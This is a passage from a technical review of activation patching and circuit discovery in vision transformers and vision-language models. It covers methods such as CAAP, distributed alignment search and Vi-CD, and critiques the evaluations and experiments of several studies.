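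One dataset contained electron microscope images of synapses in the fruit fly brain, labelled by the neurotransmitter they release. A network can recognise the neurotransmitter from these images, but human experts can't, so an explanation could teach them something new. Ordinary Grad-CAM had a DAC score of 0.28, lower than the 0.41 for random regions. The version of Grad-CAM that used the generated counterpart scored 0.62. But subtracting one image from the other scored 0.63, so most of the improvement may have come from having an aligned pair. The best method that used both the pair and the classifier scored 0.79.

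The test favours methods that use the generated image, because the score depends on copying pixels into that image, and the conventional heatmaps were computed from the real image alone. The pairs would still suit activation patching well, since a researcher could patch any layer at matching positions without having to search for them.

The main obstacle is that each pair of classes needs its own cycle-GAN, which means 15 for the six neurotransmitters but 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The classes also have to look alike. Eckstein and colleagues doubt that the method could turn a mouse into a tree, and they warn that a generator may reproduce only some of the differences between two classes.

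### A blank image as the target

A blank target image also avoids the problem of matching positions, because it has no content to match. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use one to make heatmaps for vision transformers. Their method, CAAP, works as follows for a photograph of a dog and a model with 24 layers:

1. Run the model on the photograph and save the activations of every image token at every layer.
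2. Do the same for a plain white image.
3. Choose an image square, and take its token together with the eight tokens around it.
4. Start from the white image's activations, and replace those nine tokens with their values from the photograph in layers 1 to 16, about two thirds of the model's depth.
5. Recompute the class token, which now attends to nine tokens from the photograph and to white tokens everywhere else. After layer 16, the nine tokens also update again.
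6. Record the score for "dog" as the score of the central square, and repeat for every other square.

Each token returns to its own position, so a 16 × 16 grid needs only 256 trials and the position codes stay correct. CAAP uses the raw class score instead of converting it to a recovery score. This doesn't affect the ranking of squares within an image, because they all share the same clean and blank scores.

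Izadi and colleagues stop at two thirds of the depth because image tokens gather information from elsewhere in the image as they pass through the layers. They measured this using the attention weights. In the early layers, tokens on an object increasingly attended to other tokens on the same object. After the middle layers, they attended less to those tokens and more to the background.

The method is also fast because Izadi and colleagues add a separate class token for each square and restrict what each one can attend to, so they get all the scores by running the model once instead of 256 times. Their pseudocode updates the nine transplanted tokens in the last third of the model, but the fast version, as they describe it, updates only the class tokens. The two may therefore not be exactly equivalent, although the paper claims they are.

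### Insertion and deletion scores

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph, so researchers test heatmaps indirectly. To compute a **deletion score**, they cover the pixels from highest-ranked to lowest and record the class score at each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of class score against the fraction of the image covered. Suppose an image has four equal squares and a "dog" score of 0.9. If covering the squares in order lowers the score to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the area is about 0.29. With a poor ranking, the score might go to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which gives about 0.69. A lower area is better because a good heatmap ranks the important squares first.

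An **insertion score** reverses the deletion procedure by starting from a blurred image and revealing the highest-ranked pixels first, so a higher score is better. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a combined score.

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other methods. The table below gives CAAP's scores, in percent, for the large versions of four vision transformers on ImageNet. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring point lay on the labelled object.

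| Model | Deletion | Insertion | Combined | Highest point on object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 42.7 | 73.4 | 30.8 | 73.4 |
| CLIP-L | 34.4 | 75.9 | 41.5 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2-L | 43.1 | 80.1 | 37.0 | 41.4 |
| DeiT3-L | 31.6 | 64.8 | 33.3 | 82.8 |

CAAP is a strong method on these measures, but not the best in every setting. On DeiT3-L, Libra IxG+, a method based on corrected gradients, had a better combined score. On the medium-sized versions, CAAP led on all four models, by 3.7 to 7.7 points on three of them but by only 0.5 points on DeiT3, which is smaller than the reported error. On ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult photographs, CAAP came third with 20.3, against 23.1 for RISE, an older method that covers random parts of the image.

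Izadi and colleagues got similar results with black, white, average-coloured and noisy target images. Transplanting one token without its neighbours did worst, and stopping at a middle layer worked better than stopping very early or continuing to the end.

Having to include each square's neighbours makes the heatmap less precise than its grid suggests. With 14-pixel squares, each score describes a region 42 pixels wide, and the regions for adjacent squares share six of their nine tokens. This overlap must account for some of the smoothness that Izadi and colleagues present as an advantage.

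### Does it help to use internal activations?

The most relevant comparison for activation patching is a simpler method that copies pixels instead of activations. Izadi and colleagues paste the same 3 × 3 block of squares into a white image and run the whole model on the result. If CAAP does better, the difference comes from information the tokens picked up while the model processed the original photograph.

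The combined scores printed for the pixel version contain an error. For all four models, they equal its insertion score minus the deletion score of a different baseline, apart from rounding. Using its own deletion score gives much higher values:

| Model | Pixel version, as printed | Pixel version, recalculated | CAAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 10.6 | 13.9 | 30.8 |
| CLIP-L | 14.9 | 31.5 | 41.5 |
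| DINOv2-L | 19.6 | 29.6 | 37.0 |
| DeiT3-L | 22.2 | 31.2 | 33.3 |

CAAP still leads on every model, so internal activations do seem to help, but on DeiT3 the lead shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.1.

The advantage is also small in four convolutional networks, where CAAP's combined scores were 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than the better pixel method's, which removes a block from the photograph instead of pasting it into a blank one. Izadi and colleagues write that CAAP and the pixel methods perform worse on convolutional networks, possibly because transformers are more robust to unusual inputs. The methods' insertion scores are lower on convolutional networks, but CAAP's combined scores are higher (42.1 to 49.2, against 30.8 to 41.5 for the large transformers), so the results don't clearly support this explanation.

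In DINOv2-L, the pixel version was better at finding the object: its highest point lay on the object in 52.3% of images, compared with 41.4% for CAAP. These percentages match whole numbers out of 128, so the test appears to have used 128 images, which would mean 67 hits against 53. Darcet and colleagues found that some background tokens in DINOv2 describe the whole image. If CAAP transplants one of these, the class token may get information about a dog from a patch of sky. This can't happen in the pixel version, because the model processes the patch of sky without the dog. Izadi and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they could do so by repeating the experiment on a DINOv2 model with registers.

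Even ordinary tokens carry information from the rest of their image, as in the counting experiment by Huang and Chang. A method like CAAP would attribute all of that information to the square of the image at that token's position.

### What happens to the other tokens

In standard activation patching, the model recomputes everything after the patch. A transplanted ear could change the tokens around it, which could then change the class token. CAAP blocks this route by keeping the white tokens at their saved values throughout. The transplanted tokens can influence the answer only through the class token, either directly or after they are updated in the last layers. CAAP is therefore closer to path patching.

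The fast version depends on this restriction because, if the white tokens could react, each of the 256 trials would need its own copy of them.

The restriction is reasonable for measuring what the class token can read from a given part of the image, but it's a problem for the broader claim that CAAP measures how much each part contributes to the prediction. Suppose the model recognises a dog by first combining an ear and a muzzle in a third token, which the class token then reads. Transplanting the ear alone would have no effect because the third token stays white, while transplanting the third token would have a large effect, so the heatmap would highlight that square instead. Running CAAP on some images while letting the white tokens update would show how often this matters.

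Izadi and colleagues rightly criticise deletion for missing redundant evidence. But CAAP, like other restoring patches, can miss features that the model needs in combination, unless they are close enough to fall within the same nine tokens.

### An unusual mixture

Izadi and colleagues argue that pasting pixels into a blank image produces an input unlike anything in the training data, and that using activations from a real photograph avoids this. The nine tokens come from a real photograph, but the class token attends to them alongside hundreds of tokens from a white image, a combination no photograph would produce. They acknowledge this but say it doesn't harm performance in practice.

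Different blank images give similar results, so the heatmaps don't depend on the colour white. But a model may still respond differently to a dog's ear on a blank background than to the same ear in a garden. Blank areas can also cause missingness bias, though vision transformers are less prone to it.

The paper's evaluation has a related problem, because its deletion and insertion scores change images in the same ways that the paper criticises. It objects to covering pixels because this creates unusual images and hides redundant evidence, and to revealing them on a blank or blurred background because this ignores how regions interact. As Eckstein and colleagues note about tests that remove features, a falling class score may mean that the removed features mattered, or just that the new image is unusual for the network.

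The comparison has some value because the same test is used for every method. But a high score mainly shows that the ranking predicts how the model reacts to covered and blurred images. A heatmap could describe the model's normal processing accurately and still score worse. The object test has a different weakness, because if a model recognises boats partly by the water, an accurate heatmap should include some of the water.

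A less artificial target might reduce these problems. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes an experiment on a photograph of a dog and a cat in which the target is a pixelated copy, made by replacing each image square with its average colour. The copy keeps the rough colours and layout of the scene and stays aligned with the original. It was also neutral between the two classes to within 0.01 logits, as any blank target should be. The experiment covers only one image and scores the heatmap on the same objective that the method optimises, so the paper treats the result only as a sign that the algorithm transfers to vision transformers.

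## Experiments inside vision transformers

Patching individual image tokens is easiest when the researcher controls what each token covers. The two most detailed studies of this kind use simple shapes that fit the network's grid. The network counts the shapes in one study and compares them in the other.

### A network that counts

Huang and Chang started with ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer already trained to classify photographs. It divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They trained it further on 750 artificial images to output the number of objects, from 1 to 10, and it reached 100% accuracy on the 250 images they held back. The images contained black squares, which filled one patch each, and black rectangles, which filled three. Because a rectangle counts as one object, the network couldn't solve the task by counting black patches.

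In the basic pair, the clean image shows a square and a rectangle, and the corrupted image shows only the square. Using Prisma, Huang and Chang ran six patching experiments at each layer and measured the logit for "2" minus the logit for "1":

| Copied activation | From → into | Change in count | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Clean → corrupted | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty area in the rectangle's place | Corrupted → clean | 2 to 1 | Early |
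| Square, present in both images | Clean → corrupted | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Square, present in both images | Corrupted → clean | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| Class token | Clean → corrupted | 1 to 2 | Final |
| Class token | Corrupted → clean | 2 to 1 | Final |

The first two results make sense because the rectangle's tokens in an early layer still mostly represent a black area, so pasting them into the corrupted run is much like drawing the rectangle.

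More surprisingly, pasting the square's token from the clean run into the corrupted run at the middle layers makes the network answer "2" for an image with one object. The square has the same appearance and position in both images, so its token is identical in both runs before the first layer, and patching it there would have no effect. Attention then adds information from the rest of the image, so the token differs between the runs by the middle layers. That difference can only come from the rectangle.

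A patching map of a middle layer would therefore highlight the square, even though the two images differ only in the rectangle. In a photograph of a dog, the map could likewise highlight the tokens over an unchanged fence.

It is less clear why copying the rectangle's own tokens stops working after the early layers. If each object's tokens carried the count by then, the rectangle's tokens should too. The square's token in the corrupted run may still indicate one object and outweigh the rectangle's tokens. Patching both objects together in the middle layers would test this.

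### What the probes add

Probes could decode the count from object tokens in the final layers, where patching those tokens had no effect. In the middle layers, Huang and Chang found that patching object tokens changed the answer, even though probes on those tokens did poorly.

They suggest that attention reads from the object tokens in the middle layers while it is still writing to the class token. Patching the class token at this stage would have little effect because later layers overwrite it. By the final layers, the class token already contains the relevant information, so the object tokens no longer matter. They call this account preliminary. It fits with how Izadi and colleagues transplanted image tokens only in the first two thirds of a model.

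Part of the mismatch in the middle layers may come from differences between the tests. The probe had to choose between ten counts, while the patch only had to move the answer from 1 to 2. A token could contain a signal that another object is present, which might be enough to change the answer but not enough for the probe to identify the count. A probe trained only to separate one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

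### Three and four objects

With more objects, patching usually restored only part of the count. Layers are numbered from zero:

| Objects in clean image | Objects left in corrupted image | Patched objects | Highest count reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 (layers 7–8) |
| Rectangle, two squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 2 |
| Rectangle, two squares | Two squares | Both squares | 3 (layers 6–9) |
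| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 2 (layers 6–8) |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and one square | 3 (layers 6–7) |
| Rectangle, three squares | Rectangle | Rectangle and any two squares | Never 4 |

The full count returned only when the corrupted image was missing a single object. Huang and Chang conclude that object tokens in the middle layers carry inaccurate information about the total. But the tokens they left unpatched, including those over the empty background, may also have carried the lower count and reduced the answer. Copying every image token except the class token would help distinguish these explanations. If this restored the full count, the information was present but spread across the image.

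Huang and Chang report that the patterns were general across their 20 pairs, but they don't say how many pairs followed each one. A second network trained on the same images might count differently. An unchanged object's token can carry information about a missing object, and this is the result most likely to apply to photographs because every vision transformer mixes tokens through attention, though the exact layers will probably differ.

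### Same or different

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, studied how vision transformers compare objects. They used two tasks:

- In the **discrimination task**, an image contains two coloured shapes. The answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise.
- In the **relational match-to-sample task**, an image contains two pairs of shapes. The network has to judge whether each pair matches and then compare the two judgements. Two identical red stars and two identical blue circles give the answer "same", because both pairs match. Two mismatched pairs also give "same".

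The 256 objects combined 16 shapes with 16 colours. Each object fitted inside one image square, or inside a 2 × 2 block in models with smaller squares. Lepori and colleagues trained several existing vision transformers on the two tasks, and CLIP and DINOv2 scored at least 97% on both.

In the first half of CLIP's layers, an object's tokens mostly attended to other tokens on the same object. In the discrimination task, attention to the other object peaked at layer 6. In the match-to-sample task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs, which is the order the task seems to require. Lepori and colleagues call the early within-object phase the perceptual stage and the later between-object phase the relational stage. Because attention patterns are only indirect evidence of what a network computes, the researchers used patching to test whether the early layers extract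 each object's colour and shape.

### Patching part of a token

Patching a whole token would transfer an object's colour and shape together. To transfer only one, Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger and colleagues that patches part of the token's vector.

Copying only the colour is difficult because a network needn't store it in particular entries of the vector. Suppose a token has two numbers, and the network represents colour by their sum and shape by their difference. The target token is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2. The source token is (5, 5), with a sum of 10 and a difference of 0. Copying either number from the source into the target changes both the target's colour and its shape. To copy only the colour, the researcher must change the target to (6, 4), which has the source's sum of 10 and the target's original difference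 of 2.

DAS learns which combinations of numbers to swap. It rotates both vectors into a new set of coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates and rotates the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big[(1 - m) \circ R\,h_{\text{target}} + m \circ R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, and $m$ is a mask that is 1 for coordinates copied from the source and 0 for those kept. The swapped coordinates form a subspace. An optimiser adjusts $R$ and $m$ until the swap produces the desired answer, while the network's weights stay fixed.

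For example, the target image might show a red star and a blue star, so the correct answer is "different". The source image contains a blue object, and its correct answer is also "different". If the patch transfers only the colour blue to the red star, the network should represent two blue stars and answer "same". If the patch carried over the source image's answer instead, the network would still answer "different". Lepori and colleagues also used pairs in which both images had the answer "same" and the patch should produce "different".

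In the first few layers of CLIP, patching the object tokens could change an object's colour without changing its shape, or vice versa. From layer 5 onwards, it did no better than chance. DINOv2 gave similar results. The other pretrained models and one trained from scratch generally separated colour and shape less well.

In the models that used four tokens for each object, Lepori and colleagues shuffled the four source tokens during training, so the bottom-left token of one object might supply the colour for the top-right token of another. The patches still worked, so each token apparently held the colour and shape of the whole object, even though the token covered only a quarter of it.

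### How far to trust a learned patch

A method that searches for a successful patch may find one that doesn't reflect the network's normal processing. Lepori and colleagues checked for one version of this problem by copying from the wrong object in the source image. This should also have worked if the subspace held a signal shared by all the objects, but it did no better than chance.

The match-to-sample pairs were less well controlled. In about half of them, the source image already had the answer that the patch was supposed to produce, so transferring that answer would have looked like a success. Lepori and colleagues suggest this could be why the success rate on this task stayed near 50% in later layers.

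Lepori and colleagues also acknowledge a criticism from Makelov and colleagues that DAS can be too expressive when misused, so a learned direction may change the output even though the network doesn't normally use it. The search has a lot of freedom because a rotation of a 768-number vector has almost 300,000 free parameters. Lepori and colleagues tested the patches on new images, which showed that the patches hadn't memorised the training pairs. They also applied DAS to the residual stream, as is recommended. These precautions make the result more credible, but an ordinary patch wouldn't need them because it has nothing to train.

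### Abstract relations

Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the later comparison depends on familiar colours and shapes. They replaced the colour or shape subspace of both objects with new vectors, using the same vector for both to make a match and different vectors to make a mismatch. The network responded most reliably when each new vector was the sum of two real ones, and less reliably when it was their average. Vectors sampled from the statistics of real ones worked only to a limited extent, and purely random vectors did not work. So the comparison extends beyond the exact colours and shapes in the images, but not to arbitrary inputs.

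In the match-to-sample task, they also trained a linear probe to predict whether each pair matched. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair, or its direction for "same" to the tokens of a mismatched pair. The added vector comes from a probe rather than another run, so this isn't activation patching. In CLIP, adding the vector at layer 5 reliably changed the model's final answer. As a control, they added "same" to pairs that already matched and "different" to pairs that didn't, which had little effect.

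The probe remained accurate after layer 5, but the intervention soon stopped working. Huang and Chang found the same kind of mismatch in the final layers of their counting network. Lepori and colleagues found that the intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the versions of DINO, ImageNet-trained ViT and masked autoencoder they tested. These models could still score between 87% and 94% on the task, so a network doesn't seem to need a single direction for "same" to do fairly well.

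Lepori and colleagues also tested the two stages by changing how a network learns. They trained a vision transformer from scratch on a limited set of colour and shape combinations, and it scored about 50% on the match-to-sample task, no better than guessing. They then added two training objectives, one that encouraged separate representations of colour and shape and one that encouraged attention first within objects, then within pairs and finally between pairs. Neither objective was enough alone, but with both, the network scored over 90% on new images with familiar combinations and 77.4% on new combinations. The two stages can therefore help a network learn the task, but other networks may succeed without them.

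Lepori and colleagues ran all the causal tests on the artificial shapes, but they also tested the discrimination models on 1,024 realistic computer-rendered images of objects on a table. CLIP scored 93.9% without further training, and its attention followed the same two stages. DINOv2 showed similar stages but scored only 48.0%, so this attention pattern doesn't guarantee a correct comparison.

### Two student projects

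Two unreviewed student projects tried activation patching on ordinary photographs. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, from a deep learning course at MIT, used a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The corrupted images were greyscale copies, which the model often misclassified, for example by labelling a deer as a cat.

The project patched every token at once, on the grounds that the same position has no shared meaning across photographs. It restored neighbouring layers in groups of three and averaged the rise in the correct class's probability over 1,000 images. The groups around the fourth layer and the final layers had the largest effects, although the pattern varied between images. Restoring single layers showed no distinct effect.

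The project seems to have replaced the outputs of the attention layers, although its write-up describes the patched states as the values of the tokens after each layer. Restoring those values for every token should bring back the clean answer at any layer, yet the results differ between layers. Replacing attention outputs would also fit the write-up's discussion of attention. The results may show where attention helps with coloured images, but the earlier caution about greyscale copies also applies.

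*What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a Stanford project by Rathi and Yu, studies GoogLeNet, a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer. An adversarial example is an image altered in ways people can barely see so that a network gives a wrong answer. Rathi and Yu used 256 photographs as clean images and adversarial copies as corrupted images, then patched one channel at a time.

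For each image, one channel usually stood out, and its average recovery score was about 0.2 higher than the mean across channels. But the 256 images had 184 different top channels, so no single channel explained the attacks. Even when every attack started from the same photograph, with 256 different wrong labels, there were 54 different top channels.

Almost all of these channels were in the second half of the network. Rathi and Yu take this as a sign that the early layers process the clean and adversarial images similarly. But the attack may also change many early channels slightly, so that restoring any one of them has little effect, while a later channel combines the changes.

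Adversarial pairs are unusually convenient for patching because every object is in the same place in both images. However, patching them shows which activations an attack exploits, and these may not be the ones the network normally uses to recognise the object.

### From components to circuits

Patching one component doesn't show which other components belong to the same circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm for language models that removes connections one at a time and keeps only those that affect the output. Rathi and Yu used a version of it on GoogLeNet and found that most of their circuits had just two or three channels. The circuits again differed for each image, and their average recovery score was 0.26, only slightly higher than that of the best single channels.

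Other circuit studies in vision use the word "patching" less strictly, or don't use patching to find the circuit at all. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, select neurons with gradients. For a neuron $m$ in one layer and a neuron $n$ in the next, the score is

$$|a_m| \cdot \frac{\partial \lVert a_n \rVert}{\partial a_m}$$

averaged over a set of images. A neuron scores highly if it is active and if small changes to it would strongly affect the next layer. The algorithm picks a fixed number of neurons in each layer, then revises the choice until the neurons that score well together stop changing. On 100 images of cars, it recovered all four units of a car-detecting circuit that researchers had previously found by hand in InceptionV1, along with some new ones.

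To test a circuit, Rajaram and colleagues set its neurons in one layer to zero and computed the next layer. They then restored every neuron outside the circuit to its saved value, so that the effect of zeroing could spread only through the circuit. This step resembles activation patching, but the saved values come from the same image, and the change being tested is an ablation.

The clearest test used composite images of two objects on a plain background, such as a sports car and a loafer. Rajaram and colleagues trained InceptionV1 to recognise the combinations. When they removed the sports car circuit, the network gave roughly equal probability to all the classes that included a loafer. It still recognised the loafer but no longer recognised the car, which is good evidence that the circuit was specific.

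The researchers also tried the method on CLIP, using pictures of traffic lights that had the wrong colour written on them. CLIP labelled the lights according to the writing and got only 3% right. After the researchers removed a circuit that responded to text, it got 87% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between red and green.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. They trained autoencoders at every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. For one photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for green colour, added features for round shapes in the middle layers and ended with a feature specific to this kind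 of apple.

Kim and colleagues scored the connections between features with attribution patching. They compared each feature with its median value over the dataset rather than its value on a second image. They combined the scores across all the image tokens, so the circuit describes what the network detects but not where. This avoids matching positions and makes the calculation about 200 times faster.

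To test a circuit, they replaced all the features outside it with their median values. Their measure of faithfulness works like a recovery score, with 0 for an empty circuit and 1 for the full network, averaged over circuits of different sizes. They also tested LibraGrad, a method that corrects the noisy gradients of vision transformers:

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
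| Ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that ordinary gradients can miss much of what matters in a vision transformer. Kim and colleagues evaluated the finished circuits, not the individual estimates, so the table doesn't show how close the corrected scores are to those from exact patches.

Kim and colleagues used ablation to reduce a network's reliance on misleading clues in seven ImageNet classes. For example, many photographs of freight cars include graffiti, and the network had learned to use graffiti as a clue. They found the relevant feature in the circuit for one image and removed it. After such edits, the network's score for telling real examples from images that contained only the misleading clue rose from 0.854 to 0.904 across the seven classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs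 hardly changed. So these features influence the network's answers, although the test removed them rather than exchanging them between images.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, asked what makes a feature active. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the image squares where it is strongest. In one example from CLIP, a feature that Han and colleagues call "Despair" was strongest on the floor in the background, but an attribution method traced it to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

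To check such explanations, they added squares of the photograph to a blank image, in order of importance, and measured how quickly the feature returned. Squares chosen by attribution restored it faster than the squares where it was most active. At layer 22 of the 24-layer model, about 14 of the 100 features they inspected were most active outside the area that caused them. Before layer 9, such features were rare and appeared only in the class token.

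These experiments change the input, so they aren't activation patching, but they matter for anyone who wants to patch these features. Restoring the "Despair" feature on the floor might change the network's answer, and the map would then highlight the floor instead of the pills. Kim and colleagues avoid this mistake by ignoring position, but this means they can't locate anything.

### Circuits from exact patches

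In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use exact patches both to find a circuit and to test it. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers. The corrupted image is the original photograph with the object removed and the gap filled in. For each ImageNet class, they use 128 photographs that the model classified correctly.

A connection, or edge, is what one attention head or MLP layer contributes, through the residual stream, to the input of one later component. Vi-CD works as follows:

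1. Start with every connection carrying its activation from the clean image.
2. Replace one connection with its activation from the corrupted image.
3. If the target class's logit difference hardly changes, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the clean activation and keep the connection in the circuit.
4. Repeat for the remaining connections, with all the earlier replacements still in place.

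To save time, Żukowska and colleagues treat all the attention heads in a layer as receiving the same input. This leaves about 2,000 connections of the types they list in a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer.

On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified images of their own class almost perfectly. The best gradient method needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The simplest gradient method, which is close to ordinary attribution patching, did little better than choosing connections at random.

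This is the most direct comparison of exact patches and gradient estimates in vision transformers so far, but the methods also differ in how they search. Vi-CD measures each connection after removing others, while the gradient methods rank all the connections in advance. Part of Vi-CD's advantage may come from this step-by-step search. Ranking connections by exact patches made one at a time in the intact network would help separate the effect of the search from the effect of exact patching.

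The accuracy measure also has a weakness. It uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a zebra circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues report that combining the circuits for two classes lets the model distinguish between them, which suggests that the circuits are more specific than that. Related classes also had similar circuits. For example, the circuit for one corgi breed shared more connections with the circuit for another corgi breed than with the one for revolvers.

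Repeating the search for one class with different photographs produced circuits with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity here is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of the two. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 80 have a similarity of 80 / 120 ≈ 0.67.

Żukowska and colleagues think the variation reflects real redundancy in the network. The OR logic described earlier could produce such variation. If either of two connections is enough for the answer, the search can remove one without loss but must then keep the other. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search or on small differences between the photographs. The network may therefore still use a connection that is missing from the circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses a similar instability in circuits made of neurons, with a method that guarantees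 the same selection after limited changes to the dataset.

Żukowska and colleagues also looked for circuits behind CLIP's errors on images with misleading text. They used the image with added text as the source of the behaviour and the original photograph as the corrupted image. They then removed a direction associated with the text from the circuit's activations. For large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Text around the border of the image was harder to handle, and the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size didn't give the same protection.

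These studies use quite different methods to find and test circuits:

| Study | How it finds the circuit | How it tests the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Yu | Exact patches from the clean image | Patches the whole circuit |
| Rajaram and colleagues | Activations multiplied by gradients | Sets neurons to zero |
| Kim and colleagues | Attribution patching from median values | Replaces features with their medians |
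| Żukowska and colleagues | Exact patches from an edited image | Patches everything outside the circuit, then removes directions |

Joseph and Nanda's open problem of finding the full circuit for telling cats from dogs is now partly solved, because researchers can produce a short list of connections for each class. But the list doesn't show what each connection contributes. Sparse autoencoder features have readable labels, but Kim and colleagues chose the features with gradients and left out the attention heads and MLPs that compute them. Żukowska and colleagues suggest looking next for the neurons within each connection that carry the most interpretable information.

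### The images these studies use

None of these studies patched image tokens between two separate photographs. Huang and Chang, and Lepori and colleagues, drew shapes to fit the grid. The student projects, and Żukowska and colleagues, used altered copies of one photograph, with the background in the same place. Rajaram and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues, needed no second image because they compared activations with zero or a median.

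The altered copies make exact patching practical on photographs, but they also limit what it can find. When Żukowska and colleagues remove a boat and leave the water, any evidence the network takes from the water is nearly the same in both runs, so the circuit for "boat" will leave most of it out, even if the network relies on it. They consider this an advantage because they want circuits for objects and not for backgrounds, but it is a serious omission for a researcher who wants to know why a network recognises a photograph.

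The match-to-sample experiment by Lepori and colleagues suggests a way to patch between images whose objects are in different positions. The source and target objects belonged to different pairs, so they were at different places on the grid. Patching the whole token would have transferred the source object's position along with its colour. DAS could copy the colour and leave the rest of the target token, including its position, unchanged.

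This method would be much harder to use on photographs. Lepori and colleagues had thousands of pairs with known colours and shapes, and each object filled a fixed set of tokens. To study a photograph of a dog in a garden, a researcher would first need many pairs that differ in a known property, and would still have to decide which tokens belong to the dog.

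## Patching image tokens in vision-language models

Much of the recent patching work on images uses vision-language models (VLMs), which avoid two of the difficulties with classifiers. A VLM answers in words, so a researcher can ask it almost anything about a picture and compare the logits of two possible answers, such as "blue" and "yellow". The researcher can also change the image and keep the question the same, so that each word of the question has the same position in both runs. Because language researchers can apply their existing methods to VLMs with few changes, many of the experiments are about how the language model uses visual information, and few are about how the image encoder produces it.

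### Where to patch

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a connector converts the vectors into image tokens that a language model can process, sometimes merging neighbouring ones. The language model receives the image tokens followed by the question, and produces its answer from the last text position. There are three main places to patch:

- **The image encoder.** The question has no influence here, so a patch tests how the model processes the picture.
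- **The image tokens inside the language model.** A patch tests whether the rest of the computation still depends on what these tokens contain.
- **The final text position.** A patch tests how much of the decision has already reached the place where the model produces its answer.

In most of these language models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information flows only from the image to the question. After the last layer, a patch at the final text position always transfers the source run's answer, but a patch at the image tokens has no effect because no later layer remains to move their information to the text. Researchers therefore want to know at which layer the answer stops depending on the image tokens and starts depending on the text tokens instead.

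### Full-sequence and last-token patching

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* studies pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. VLMs sometimes call the banana yellow, either because they failed to register the blue or because they registered it but answered from general knowledge. The study favours the second explanation.

In its patching experiment, the source run uses an ordinary yellow banana and the target run uses the blue one, with the same question. The researchers patched one middle layer in each of nine models, with 100 pairs of pictures per model, and counted how often the answer flipped from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. Patching only the last token left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, and flipped 0% to 1% from "blue" to "yellow". Patching every position flipped 60% to 84%. The researchers then patched the image tokens and the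 text tokens separately:

| Model | All tokens | Image tokens | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78% | 77% | 1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82% | 57% | 0% |
| InternVL2 8B | 63% | 51% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73% | 73% | 0% |
| InternVL2 26B | 72% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84% | 84% | 0% |

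The flip rates in the first column only measure how often the model calls the blue banana blue and the yellow banana yellow, because replacing the residual stream at every position produces the source run's answer at any layer, as in an image encoder. The paper suggests that redundancy between layers explains some of the pictures that didn't flip, but a full replacement leaves no other route for information from the original picture to reach the answer.

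The paper also reports that no answer flipped from "yellow" to "blue" in 900 trials, and cites this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But the source picture always showed the usual colour, so a reverse flip would have required the model to call a yellow banana blue. Patching from the blue banana into the yellow one would test whether the effect also runs in reverse.

Patching image and text tokens separately is more useful, because each patch leaves part of the target run in place. In most of the models, patching the image tokens alone at the chosen layer produced the whole effect. In Qwen2-VL 7B, 25 of the 82 flips required patching both groups together, which is the AND pattern from the made-up cat classifier. The text tokens probably already contained some information about the color blue.

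These patching results don't explain why models fail, because an answer can only flip from "blue" to "yellow" if the model originally answered correctly, so the evidence about failures comes from other measurements. Probes could decode the colour from early layers with almost the same confidence whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The overall distance between the activations for the blue and yellow versions was also similar in both cases. The information was therefore present when the model failed, but a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use at that point, as Huang and Chang found in their counting network.

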